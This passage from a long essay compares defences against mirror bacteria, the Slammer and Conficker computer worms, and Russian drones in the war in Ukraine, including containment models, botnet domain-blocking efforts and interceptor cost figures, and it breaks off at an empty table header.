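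By the same symmetry, the mirror image of a drug should attack a mirror bacterium exactly as the original attacks the natural bacterium, so chemists already know the structures of many drugs that ought to work. They would still have to check that the mirror drugs are safe for people and reach the infected tissue. Vaccines also look possible. When researchers attached fragments of mirror protein to ordinary carrier proteins and injected them into mice, the mice produced plenty of antibodies.

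Defenders can design and partly test countermeasures at least a decade before mirror bacteria exist, and the bacteria will never be able to think. The defenders have depth and knowledge of the opponent, two of the kinds of intellectual superiority set out at the beginning. Nevertheless, the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the group found no countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

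The difficulty is getting treatments to every organism that needs them. A sick person can go to a clinic, and a farmer can treat a field, but nobody can give a course of antibiotics to every wild beetle, frog and oak. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), developing treatments for humans and getting them to everyone would be extremely difficult, and doing so for all affected species and the environment would probably be impossible.

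The sterile flies now produced to control screwworm can cover about 520,000 square kilometres, and the Earth's land area is nearly 300 times as large. Sterile males also find their own targets, which a drug cannot do. Even a treatment that reached everywhere and killed 99.9% of the bacteria would set the population back by only ten doublings. The survivors would include any that resisted the drug, so the next round would be less effective.

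Crops that resist mirror bacteria would have the same limitation. Breeders could perhaps protect wheat, because farmers replant it every year, but nobody replants a rainforest. Wild species also matter to people who depend on farms, because other species may rely on them for food or shelter. According to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks in *The Debrief*, losing such "keystone species" could indirectly cause severe ecological disruption.

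Mirror phages, made to infect mirror bacteria, could solve part of the delivery problem because they would multiply wherever they found their prey, so nobody would have to carry them to every pond. According to the report, they could reduce the maximum number of mirror bacteria but have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm. Like predators released against hostile probes, they would probably reduce their prey without eliminating it. A smaller population in the soil may not protect an animal that a few mirror bacteria can kill.

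So the civilisation could out-think the mirror bacterium and still lose to it. A more intelligent defender might invent a better way to deliver the remedy, such as an agent that spreads by itself and kills every mirror bacterium. But nobody has described a method that would work on this scale, and a self-spreading agent would be another replicator loose in the biosphere.

### Doubts about survival and infection

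Other scientists think the threat is less severe, partly because mirror bacteria may remain out of reach for a long time. Adamala and colleagues judged that they were probably at least a decade away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives a range of ten to 30 years. Experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 mostly thought they were at least decades away, though they did not rule out a sudden breakthrough, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). AI may shorten these timelines. An October 2026 commentary in The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, lists progress in AI among the things bringing mirror life closer.

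A stronger objection is that mirror bacteria would struggle to find food, because most of the sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for them. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) models mirror and natural microbes competing for three kinds of food: natural-handed, mirror-handed and without handedness. Both can use food without handedness, but natural microbes have much more of the natural-handed food to themselves. In these models, poor nutrition and competition severely limit mirror bacteria across a broad range of conditions. A comment in Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* presents the result as evidence that natural cells would outcompete mirror bacteria in the wild.

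Adamala and colleagues had already answered part of this. Many common bacteria grow well in the laboratory on nutrients without handedness, and many natural environments, including the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough of these nutrients to support growth. They accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at getting food, but think having fewer predators might make up for it.

The disagreement is about whether escaping predators and phages would make up for slower growth. Suppose the number of ordinary bacteria in a pond stays constant because deaths balance divisions, and predators and phages cause half of the deaths. A mirror version that escaped both would increase if it divided more than half as fast as the ordinary one. If they caused only a tenth of the deaths, it would have to divide more than 90% as fast. The share of deaths they cause and the relative division rate of mirror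 bacteria probably both vary widely between habitats. A model that shows mirror bacteria failing in most habitats therefore makes a global invasion less likely, but a few favourable habitats could be enough to keep exposing animals and plants to infection.

The third dispute is about the immune system. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports objections from David Perrin, who expects the immune system to have some capacity against mirror bacteria and points out that some drugs would be available. He also doubts that the molecules bacteria use to harm their hosts would work in mirror form. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* (2025), a hypothesis article, adds that some immune defences do not depend on handedness. For example, one blood protein bonds to chemical groups common on microbial surfaces, and immune cells attack with reactive forms of oxygen.

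The same article argues, much less convincingly, that a mirror cell could hardly produce energy because the rotating enzyme that makes its fuel would run backwards. The enzyme would turn the other way but still make fuel, just as a mirror-image windmill would still grind corn. Protons would cross the mirror-image membrane from outside to inside, as they do in an ordinary bacterium.

The points about immunity are more serious. Adamala and colleagues expect the immune system to be severely impaired but not absent, so the outcome depends on whether the remaining defences kill mirror bacteria faster than they divide. People born without certain parts of the immune system can die of ordinary bacterial infections even though the other parts work, which suggests that a partial defence may be too slow. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary bacteria have working ways to attack the host. The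 British experts said it is unknown how far a reduced ability to cause disease would offset mirror bacteria's evasion of immunity, but that even a small amount of growth inside a host could be harmful.

Experiments cannot easily settle the matter. Researchers can test a mirror drug on an ordinary bacterium, which by symmetry is equivalent to testing an ordinary drug on a mirror bacterium. The equivalent test for infection would put an ordinary bacterium into a mirror mouse, and mirror mice don't exist. Studies of separate mirror molecules can narrow the uncertainty, but a full test would require the organism that Adamala and colleagues want nobody to make. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist quoted in Scientific American, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive and thinks the alarm is premature. If he is wrong, making them would be a permanent mistake, while a ban would sacrifice little even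 if he is right, because the useful mirror molecules can be made without living cells.

### Agreeing not to make them

By late 2026 most of the official advice favoured prevention. The experts at the British meeting wanted an international agreement to monitor research on self-replicating mirror cells, but warned against stopping all work on mirror molecules, some of which could become medicines. WHO describes the next decade as a window to pre-empt the risk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, proposes a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

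The US National Academies have not gone as far. Their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussions at a workshop, not an agreed recommendation. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which exists to discuss these risks, requested the workshop, according to the National Academies.

Any rules will need to distinguish carefully between mirror molecules and mirror life. Adamala and colleagues would keep most research on mirror molecules free of new restrictions, but would prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Ting Zhu, a chemist who works on mirror molecules, warns in Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* that some of the molecules could themselves be toxic or become pollutants. At a debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher preferred a few clear, narrow limits to broad global rules meant to anticipate every danger (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy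 Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)).

Voluntary restraint has already had some effect. Nearly 100 experts met in Paris in 2025, and some researchers agreed to stop work towards mirror life, though participants judged that self-regulation would not be enough (Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several funders have refused to pay for such work.

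Prevention has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's hope that every civilisation would refrain from releasing probes, because a single exception would defeat it. The odds are better for mirror bacteria, since only a few laboratories could attempt the work, and it would need large investments and major advances that others might notice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the problem should be easier than nuclear weapons were, because governments already had those when scientists raised the alarm, whereas nobody has a mirror bacterium and the risks clearly outweigh the benefits. A weapon that would also infect its owner's population and crops has little military value, although a government might wrongly believe it could control one.

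Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn against waiting for signs of danger, because they expect few reliable ones and the first successful experiment might already make containment impossible. They want the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects somebody else is trying. Secret preparations, even defensive ones, could start the race they were meant to prevent. Gubrud had the same fear about nanotechnology shields. Adamala and colleagues likewise want any research on countermeasures to be open and international.

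Kalra and colleagues still see countermeasures as a limited fallback. Detection would have to come first, and the British experts say that current disease surveillance would miss mirror life because it recognises only natural molecules. The first proposed test dates from November 2026. Nield, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, describes a plan by researchers at Strathclyde and Durham universities to add fluorescent dyes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists. They have not tried it yet, but they can begin with ordinary cells, whose signal should be the reverse of a mirror cell's. A working detector might help to protect hospitals or crops. It could also give early warning of an invasion among wild species, but nobody knows how to stop one.

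## Two computer worms: Slammer and Conficker

The hardest part of fighting mirror bacteria would be delivering the remedy to every organism that needs it. Repairs can also fail to reach the computers that need them, even though a software company can offer one to every connected machine in the world on the same day. Slammer in 2003 and Conficker from 2008, two of the best-documented outbreaks of self-copying software, each spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a repair.

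A computer worm usually spreads by exploiting a flaw that lets it run on a machine without the owner doing anything. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) traces the name to 1982, when two Xerox researchers used it for harmless programs that moved through a local network doing maintenance on each computer. The first well-known worm to break into machines infected several thousand of them in 1988 and disrupted communication across the internet.

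### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of 60 English words. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to internet addresses picked at random. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that a copy fitted into a single message and needed no reply, so a machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and its population took about 37 minutes to double.

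If 75,000 machines were vulnerable, one address in 57,000 was a target, and a copy that tried 4,000 addresses a second would hit one about every 14 seconds. From the observed spread, Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy infected about seven machines a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. The faster rate makes sense if more machines were vulnerable than they could count. They give 8.5 seconds as the doubling time, but new copies start infecting others at once, so 8.5 seconds is the τ of the exponential formula, and the population would have doubled in about six seconds.

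Even at the slower published rate, 16 doublings take two minutes and 16 seconds and turn one infected machine into 65,536. Slammer took somewhat longer because its own traffic clogged the networks, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and think the true number was higher.

People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many networks were discarding every message sent to the port, or numbered entry point, that the worm attacked. Conditions were ideal for such a filter because the worm was easy to recognise and hardly any essential traffic used that port. The filters eased congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Even a detector that noticed the first infection immediately would have given the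 defenders little more than two minutes.

Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer article by the same researchers, reports that the worm also disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. A more sophisticated worm might have stopped sending copies once it had infected every machine it could. Defenders would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Such a worm could stay dormant until it received commands, like the scattered seeds Kurzweil describes.

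The researchers describe the programming skill of Slammer's author as decent but unremarkable. The author took much of the code from a published demonstration of the flaw. Mistakes in the part that picks random addresses confined each copy to a limited set of them, but this hardly mattered, because different copies started at different points and together they covered the internet.

The defenders also had plenty of time to prepare. David Litchfield, a security researcher, discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a repair before the flaw became public. About six months later, tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. Even during the Code Red outbreak in 2001, most owners of vulnerable machines took 16 days to install the repair. Slammer spread even though defenders fully understood the flaw and had a working repair, because nobody could make thousands of separate owners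 install it.

### How fast a defence would have to be

*Internet Quarantine* examines how quickly a defence must react to a worm and how much of the internet it must cover. Its simulations use a worm modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tries ten random addresses per second. A defence succeeds if, in 95% of runs, the worm infects no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines in 24 hours.

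The simulations compare blacklisting, which blocks the address of each infected machine once the defenders have identified it, with content filtering, which blocks every message that contains a recognisable piece of the worm's code. Blacklisting is a kind of force, because the list grows with the number of infected machines. To filter by content, the defenders have to find a recognisable piece of code only once, however far the worm has spread.

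When every network took part, blacklisting succeeded only if the defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. An infected machine in this simulation also took 20 minutes, on average, to find its first victim, so the result matches the rule that defenders can shrink a population only if the average replicator lasts less than τ. Content filtering succeeded with a reaction time of up to two hours.

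By this measure, the operators who filtered Slammer within an hour would have been fast enough to stop a worm like Code Red, if every network had joined in. Faster worms leave much less time. To keep infections to 10% when a worm tries 100 addresses a second, defenders must react within three minutes if they use blacklisting, or 18 minutes if they use content filtering. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering has to start within two minutes.

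Slammer is close to that last case. A worm's growth rate depends on tries per second multiplied by vulnerable machines, so 4,000 tries per second among 75,000 machines are equivalent to about 830 among 360,000. The defenders would have had roughly two minutes to notice the worm, describe it and install a filter everywhere.

The other difficulty is putting filters everywhere. In a simulation of Code Red with a two-hour reaction time, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day when three quarters of customer networks had filters. Filters at the 40 largest internet service providers were more effective, keeping infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through a few big networks.

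Even filtering by the 100 largest providers could not contain a worm ten times faster. Their filters blocked 99.7% of the paths between networks, but in the simulations the worm could still infect 18% of the machines within a day, however quickly the defenders reacted, because it kept multiplying through the remaining paths. Freitas's net against airborne machines had the same problem with the few machines that hid inside insects.

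Moore and colleagues think containment is easier to automate than repair, since filtering out a worm requires recognising it but not understanding the flaw it exploits. The Slammer researchers likewise conclude that defences against fast worms must be automatic. People would have to do the thinking beforehand and build it into the filters, as Drexler wanted to do with his shields.

If a worm rewrote itself in every copy, an automatic filter could need a separate description for each infected machine, which would make content filtering no better than blacklisting. If a worm spread through the port used for ordinary web pages, a crude filter could also block legitimate web traffic and do more harm than the worm.

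### Conficker's daily list of names

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft published an urgent patch for the Windows flaw that it exploited. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's report for the US Department of Homeland Security, is based on interviews with 15 of the defenders. It records that attacks on one monitored network rose from about 3,000 to 115,000 an hour between six in the evening and nine the next morning. Attacks therefore doubled about every three hours, some 1,200 times slower than Slammer. The true rate may have been a little faster, because the 3,000 includes attacks by older worms.

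The bigger difference was that Conficker's creators, possibly a single person, could change it after releasing it. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers controlled by somebody other than their owners. If a botnet gets its instructions from a fixed address, defenders can shut that address down. Conficker therefore calculated a new list of 250 meaningless domain names every day and tried to contact them. Its creators could calculate the same list in advance, register any one of the names and leave new code there. To cut the machines off, defenders had to block all 250 names each day.

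Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated its lists, so they too knew each day's domain names in advance. By registering the names themselves, they could stop the worm's creators from using them and count the infected machines that contacted them. They could not tell those machines to delete the worm, because Conficker accepted only code digitally signed with its creators' secret key. Anyone who tried to send false orders to hostile probes over a well-protected channel would face the same obstacle.

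The authors released five main versions in less than five months.

| Version | First seen | Names generated each day | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250, in 5 top-level domains | |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250, in 8 top-level domains | Spreads through USB sticks and weak passwords; disables anti-virus programs |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Same as B | Can receive new code without contacting a domain |
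| C | By early March 2009 | 50,000, in 110 top-level domains | Infected machines pass new code to one another |
| E | 7 April 2009 | | Installs a spam program and fake anti-virus software on machines with C |

A top-level domain is the last part of an internet name, such as .com or .cn, and each has its own operator. At first, a few researchers registered Conficker's names one by one and paid the fees themselves. They knew this method might fail. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used it against another botnet, Srizbi, but could not afford to continue after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

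In early February 2009, researchers, Microsoft and the companies that ran the main top-level domains met in Atlanta and agreed on a joint effort, later named the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, waived its fees for the first time. The operator of China's .cn domain agreed to block Conficker's .cn names sooner than the group had expected. When Microsoft announced the partnership on 12 February, the group had already registered every name that Conficker would generate in the next ten days.

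Version B++ appeared four days after the announcement, and C soon followed. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) estimates that C kept as little as 15% of B's code, and suggests that the new naming scheme may have been a "direct retort" to the blocking. The group had less than three weeks to recruit operators in more than 100 countries before C began using its longer lists on 1 April.

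Blocking domain names had been an excellent countermeasure because the effort required did not depend on how many machines the worm had infected. Blocking 250 names cut off five million machines as easily as five thousand. But the effort did depend on the number of names, which the worm's creators controlled. They changed the program so that defenders had to block 200 times as many.

Longer lists also made mistakes more likely. If the defenders overlooked one name in 100,000, they would miss one about every 400 days when there were 250 names a day, but one every two days when there were 50,000. Each machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so a single missed name would let the worm's authors reach about 1% of those machines that day. In *Conficker Summary and Review*, written for ICANN, Piscitello (2010) concludes that blocking names does not scale. Some countries'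 operators could not block a name without a court order, and even a one-day delay could be too long.

In March the group failed to register a few of the names used by the older versions, which let the worm's authors upgrade nearly a million machines to C. But it then blocked all the names for 1 April, and nothing happened that day, despite alarming press coverage. This was easier because the authors had written the date into the program, where researchers could read it weeks in advance.

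Conficker's authors also kept up with cryptography. MD6, a method for computing a digital fingerprint of a file, became public in October 2008, and version B was using it by late December. In January 2009 MD6's designers corrected an error in their own program. Porras and colleagues confirmed that Conficker B contained the same error but found that it offered no way to take over infected machines. Version C included the designers' correction.

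Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were partly a distraction. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009) describes the other channel, a peer-to-peer system in which infected machines find each other and share new code directly. Blocking the names could not stop it. On 7 April Conficker's authors used this channel to distribute version E, which installed a program for sending spam and another that tricked people into paying for fake anti-virus software. Version E was set to remove itself on 3 May, and no further version had appeared by the time the Rendon Group wrote its report.

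### Containment without a cure

Apart from the mistakes in March, the defenders kept machines with versions A and B cut off from the worm's authors. Most of the infected machines had these versions, which lacked a peer-to-peer channel. The blocking did not stop version E from reaching machines with version C. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the defenders had kept the authors from controlling the botnet, which is too generous overall but fits A and B much better.

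It is uncertain how much the blocking prevented, because the interviewees were judging their own work and did not know what Conficker's authors had intended. The Rendon Group thinks the authors "did not seem to have tried" their hardest, and that the publicity may have scared them off. Several interviewees believed that a determined author would have found another gap.

The defenders failed to remove Conficker. A year after its release, between five and thirteen million computers still had version A or B. Microsoft had published a removal tool in January 2009, and the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, had shown that the worm's seemingly random file names followed a rule that defenders could use to find the files. But nobody could make computer owners use either method. Many had unlicensed copies of Windows, which were less likely to get security fixes.

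Symantec, an anti-virus company, estimated in May 2009 that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. If the total was about five million and roughly steady, owners must have been cleaning or discarding about 1% of the infected machines every day. To eliminate the worm, they would have had to clean or discard machines faster than it infected them, and keep doing so for years.

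The blocking had to continue for as long as infected machines remained, much like the release of sterile screwworm flies at the Darién Gap. Most of the people doing it were volunteers with other jobs. When asked what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the interviewees most often said to prepare for a longer effort. Some national operators later stopped blocking the domain names for version C.

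*Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years later, although its creators had abandoned it. If about seven million machines were infected in late 2009, as one estimate in Piscitello's review suggests, the number halved only about every two years. Much of that decline may have come from people replacing old computers.

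Australia, Germany and Ireland each ran a national campaign to clean infected computers. Asghari and colleagues, quoted in The Register (2015), found no evidence that these campaigns had any effect on the clean-up. Differences between countries in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more. The researchers suggest that some internet providers may have thought a botnet that nobody controlled was too small a threat to act on. Successful blocking may therefore have weakened the case for cleaning the remaining machines. Leaving them infected was risky because some also carried GameOver Zeus, a separate botnet.

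### Worms that repair machines

If owners will not install a patch, a worm could install it for them. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows machines through the same flaw as the hostile worm Blaster. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. But it scanned for new machines so heavily that its traffic clogged networks, including the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

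This harm is hard to avoid in a worm that has to be fast. Slammer did its damage through traffic alone, so a repairing worm that spread in the same way and as fast would have caused similar disruption. A slower one would have arrived too late. Even a repairing worm as fast as Slammer, if it had started from one machine a minute later, would have been seven doublings behind and would have reached fewer than one in a hundred of the vulnerable machines before Slammer did.

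The repairing worm could do better if it entered machines that the hostile worm had already infected, as Welchia did. Conficker's creators made this difficult. According to Porras and colleagues, version C closed the flaw after infecting a machine and left an entrance that only its creators and other infected machines could use.

A slow repair worm released months before an outbreak could avoid both the congestion and the race. It would still break into computers without permission and restart some of them at bad moments, perhaps in a hospital or a factory. The maintenance worms at Xerox did not have this problem because they ran on the company's own network. Software that updates itself with the owner's consent achieves the same result, and a faulty update cannot copy itself to machines whose owners have not agreed to it.

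### A fast worm and a thinking opponent

Slammer was a mindless replicator, and its defenders were far more intelligent. Because the worm never changed, their filter worked against every copy once they had it. They lost because ten minutes was too little time for people to think and act. A smarter defender would have helped only by working at machine speed or by persuading owners to install the patch in the six months before the attack.

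Conficker spread far more slowly than Slammer but infected at least 65 times as many machines. Twelve weeks passed between its appearance and the announcement of the Working Group. At the growth rate of the first night, that is long enough for more than 600 doublings, and the worm needed about 22 to reach five million machines. Both worms spread too fast for people to organise a defence while infections were still rare.

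Conficker spread slowly enough to leave time to fight over what the infected machines would do next, and intelligence counted on both sides. Porras and colleagues published their first analysis of version C within days of its release. Several interviewees told the Rendon Group that if this work had taken six months, it would have come far too late. But the people who wrote the worm were learning too, and within weeks they had made it much harder to sustain a countermeasure that would have worked permanently against Slammer.

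The defenders' most useful discovery was that the infected machines could not find a way round the blocking on their own and had to wait for people to send them new code. By cutting that connection, the group stopped most of the infected machines from adapting, although it could not remove the worm from them. A worm that could reason as it spread would not depend on such a connection.

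## Drone warfare in Ukraine and the race to adapt

The drones in Russia's war against Ukraine do not copy themselves and, like Conficker, depend on people for improvements. But factories replace lost drones by the million, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to the target, and engineers on both sides redesign them whenever the enemy finds a way to counter them. The war is the best-documented current example of defence against cheap, numerous and increasingly autonomous weapons. Most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials, who are not impartial, and outsiders can check few of them.

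### From jamming to drones that steer themselves

Most drones near the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft whose pilots steer by live video. At first the video and the commands travelled by radio, so defenders jammed them by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Pilots moved to frequencies the jammers did not cover, and defenders then jammed those too. A war correspondent quoted by the American think tank CEPA said that by summer 2025 Russian units were also trying frequency hopping, in which the radio link keeps switching channels.

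In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that unreel a thin glass fibre behind them and send and receive all their signals through it. Jamming doesn't affect these signals because they don't travel through the air. In CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, the military analyst Mick Ryan reports that Russia was first with these drones and still led in their use when he visited Ukraine in October 2025.

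A fibre limits how far a drone can fly. Onboard target recognition avoids jamming without that limit, because software finds the target in the camera image and steers the drone to it even if the radio link fails. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes Ukrainian drones that work this way, cost a few thousand dollars and reach 30 to 200 kilometres. Analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles at those distances in May 2026.

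People still do most of the thinking. The former Ukrainian defence minister Zagorodnyuk (2026) writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that fully autonomous weapons often fall short of expectations in battle, and that software more often supplements human judgement than replaces it.

### Interceptors and jet engines

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that flies up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on impact. It began launching them in 2022 and now builds its own versions, called Geran. Ukrainian crews shot at the drones with machine guns, and electronic-warfare units fed them false satellite positions to send them off course. Russia then made the navigation more resistant to interference, flew the drones higher and sent more of them. A researcher quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles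 for new interceptor tech* (2026) describes a rise from about 400 drones a month in 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026.

Ukraine next responded with the interceptor drone, a fast FPV drone that a pilot flies into the Shahed. Interceptors made more than 70% of the Shahed kills over Kyiv in February 2026, according to army figures reported in Air Force Times (2026). The interception rate for all drones peaked at around 95% in May, according to the Kyiv Independent, while the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives a monthly average of 91.5%.

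By then Russia had responded with the jet-powered Geran-4. Russia began developing it specifically to defeat interceptor drones and first used it in combat in May 2026, according to Ukraine's defence intelligence in Online.UA's *DIU published data on the Russian jet drone "Geran-4"*. It reaches 500 km/h, compared with about 185 km/h for the propeller model. Launches of fast drones rose from around 450 in June to 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in the Reuters report *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, published in The Straits Times.

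Despite a year's warning and plenty of ideas, Ukraine had not produced a countermeasure to Russia's jet-powered drones in useful numbers. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026) dates the first jet-powered Shaheds to June 2025, and Libertad Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla interceptores de 20.000 euros para contrarrestar los drones a reacción* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian state began funding countermeasures that summer. Eight companies said last winter that their fast interceptors were ready, but Mukhina's *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that combat proved them wrong. In a trial in July 2026, many interceptors were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and some crashed into fields and forests. By September, more than 60 companies were working on the problem, but only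 a handful had shown results.

Ukraine's defences have since regained some of their effectiveness. President Zelensky said that Ukraine stopped about 55% of the 2,730 jet drones that Russia launched in September. On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% or more, and at 95 to 100% for ordinary Shaheds (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026)). The General Staff's figures for October (UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026)) and for a week in late November (UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*) together allow a rough count of the jet drones that got through.

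| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched per week | Share stopped | Not stopped, per week | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 637 | 55% | 287 | Zelensky, in Kyiv Independent |
| October | about 890 | 66% | about 300 | General Staff, in UA.News |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 255 | General Staff, in UA.News |

Between September and late November, the defenders cut the share of jet drones they failed to stop from 45% to 23%. But Russia launched 77% more of them, so the number that got through each week fell by only 11%. The October row is an estimate from the published totals.

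The recovery also relies heavily on fighter aircraft. Drapatyi credits F-16s with 40% of the jet drones shot down and says air-to-air missiles are in short supply. The air-power analyst Justin Bronk warns in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026) that hunting drones is using up the aircraft's limited flying hours faster than Ukraine can sustain.

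The defence is doing better against slower drones at the front. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports the General Staff's claim that Ukrainian forces stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones (91%) in the week to 4 November. The General Staff did not say how its forces stopped them.

### How long an advantage lasts

In an arms race, each side builds more or better weapons because the other side does. Gubrud's rival states would race mainly to build more. Russia and Ukraine are also racing to change their designs, and several people have tried to measure how fast they do it.

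The drone analyst Samuel Bendett estimated in summer 2025 that each cycle of new drones and new defences took two weeks to three months. Ukrainian planners told Ryan that a technique for evading Russian air defences could be out of date a week or two after it worked. In *Time Domain*, the former prime minister Honcharuk (2026) proposes judging every decision by how much time it gains before the enemy finds a response. He says the best units fix small things overnight, make engineering changes about every six weeks and introduce a new generation of equipment about every six months.

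Honcharuk also claims that a unit that updates its technology and tactics every six weeks will outperform one that does so once a year, even if the faster unit is smaller. This is plausible, but his main examples are two very successful units, and he does not look for units that adapted quickly and still lost. He also chairs a company that makes autonomous weapons.

How long an advantage lasts seems to depend on what the enemy has to change. In October 2025 Russian vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine fitted thermal cameras to many of them. CEPA reports that Russian gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day in early December and fell to about ten by the end of the year, so the advantage lasted roughly two months. The jet drones have kept much of their advantage for seven months. Ukraine could add cameras to the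 drones it already had, but a faster interceptor needs a new airframe, a new engine and retrained pilots.

Devising a countermeasure can be the quickest part of responding to a new drone. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says in Kyiv Independent's *New interceptor drone destroys two Russian Geran-5 drones in first week* that his team went from concept to successful tests in one month. But manufacturers cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* expected to need up to six months to build enough of the new interceptors and train people to fly them. Cheap anti-aircraft missiles took two years of funding to reach the first prototypes, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina pregătește două rachete dezvoltate intern pentru a lupta cu dronele Geran*.

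Production speed therefore limits how much an army gains from a new idea. Suppose the enemy takes four months to counter any new weapon after first facing it. An army that equips all its units within a month of first using the weapon has three months of full advantage. An army that takes three months has only one month, and one that takes five has none, because the enemy can counter the weapon before every unit has it.

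The lead has changed hands several times. Ryan writes that Ukraine "out-thought" Russian commanders for much of the war, but by late 2025 he judged Russia slightly ahead in adapting. One reason was that Russia built large numbers of a few drone models, while Ukraine used dozens or even hundreds of models, which complicated supply and training. CFR reports that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days in February 2026, largely because it had scaled up its drone operations. Jet drones became prominent that summer.

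Both sides produce enough drones for a good idea to make a difference. According to a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian output grew from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. Growth has slowed since. In July 2026 Zelensky put production at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* expected only 5 to 6 million for 2026, and Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's total at 1.2 to 1.8 million a year. Russia concentrates more on long-range drones. Breaking Defense puts Russian output at more than 6,000 one-way attack drones a month, and Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered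 ones.

### What the defenders can afford

Suppose an attack drone costs a, each attempt to stop one costs d, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. Stopping one drone takes 1/p attempts on average, so it costs d/p. An attacker with a budget A can buy A/a drones, and a defender with a budget D can stop D·p/d of them. The defender keeps pace only if

d/(p·a) ≤ D/A

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that Ukraine spent $84.1 billion on its military in 2025 and Russia $190 billion, so D/A is about 0.44. Air Force Times reports that an ordinary Shahed costs as little as $35,000, a Patriot missile more than $3 million, and an interceptor drone $3,000 to $5,000, with a success rate above 60%. Libertad Digital reports that Ukraine wants new missiles costing $20,000 to $25,000 each to shoot down jet drones, and that an American AIM-9X costs about $500,000. Mediafax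 estimates that an ordinary Geran costs about $70,000 and a jet version tens of thousands more, so the table uses $100,000 for the jet version.

| Defence | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost of attacking drone | d/(p·a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
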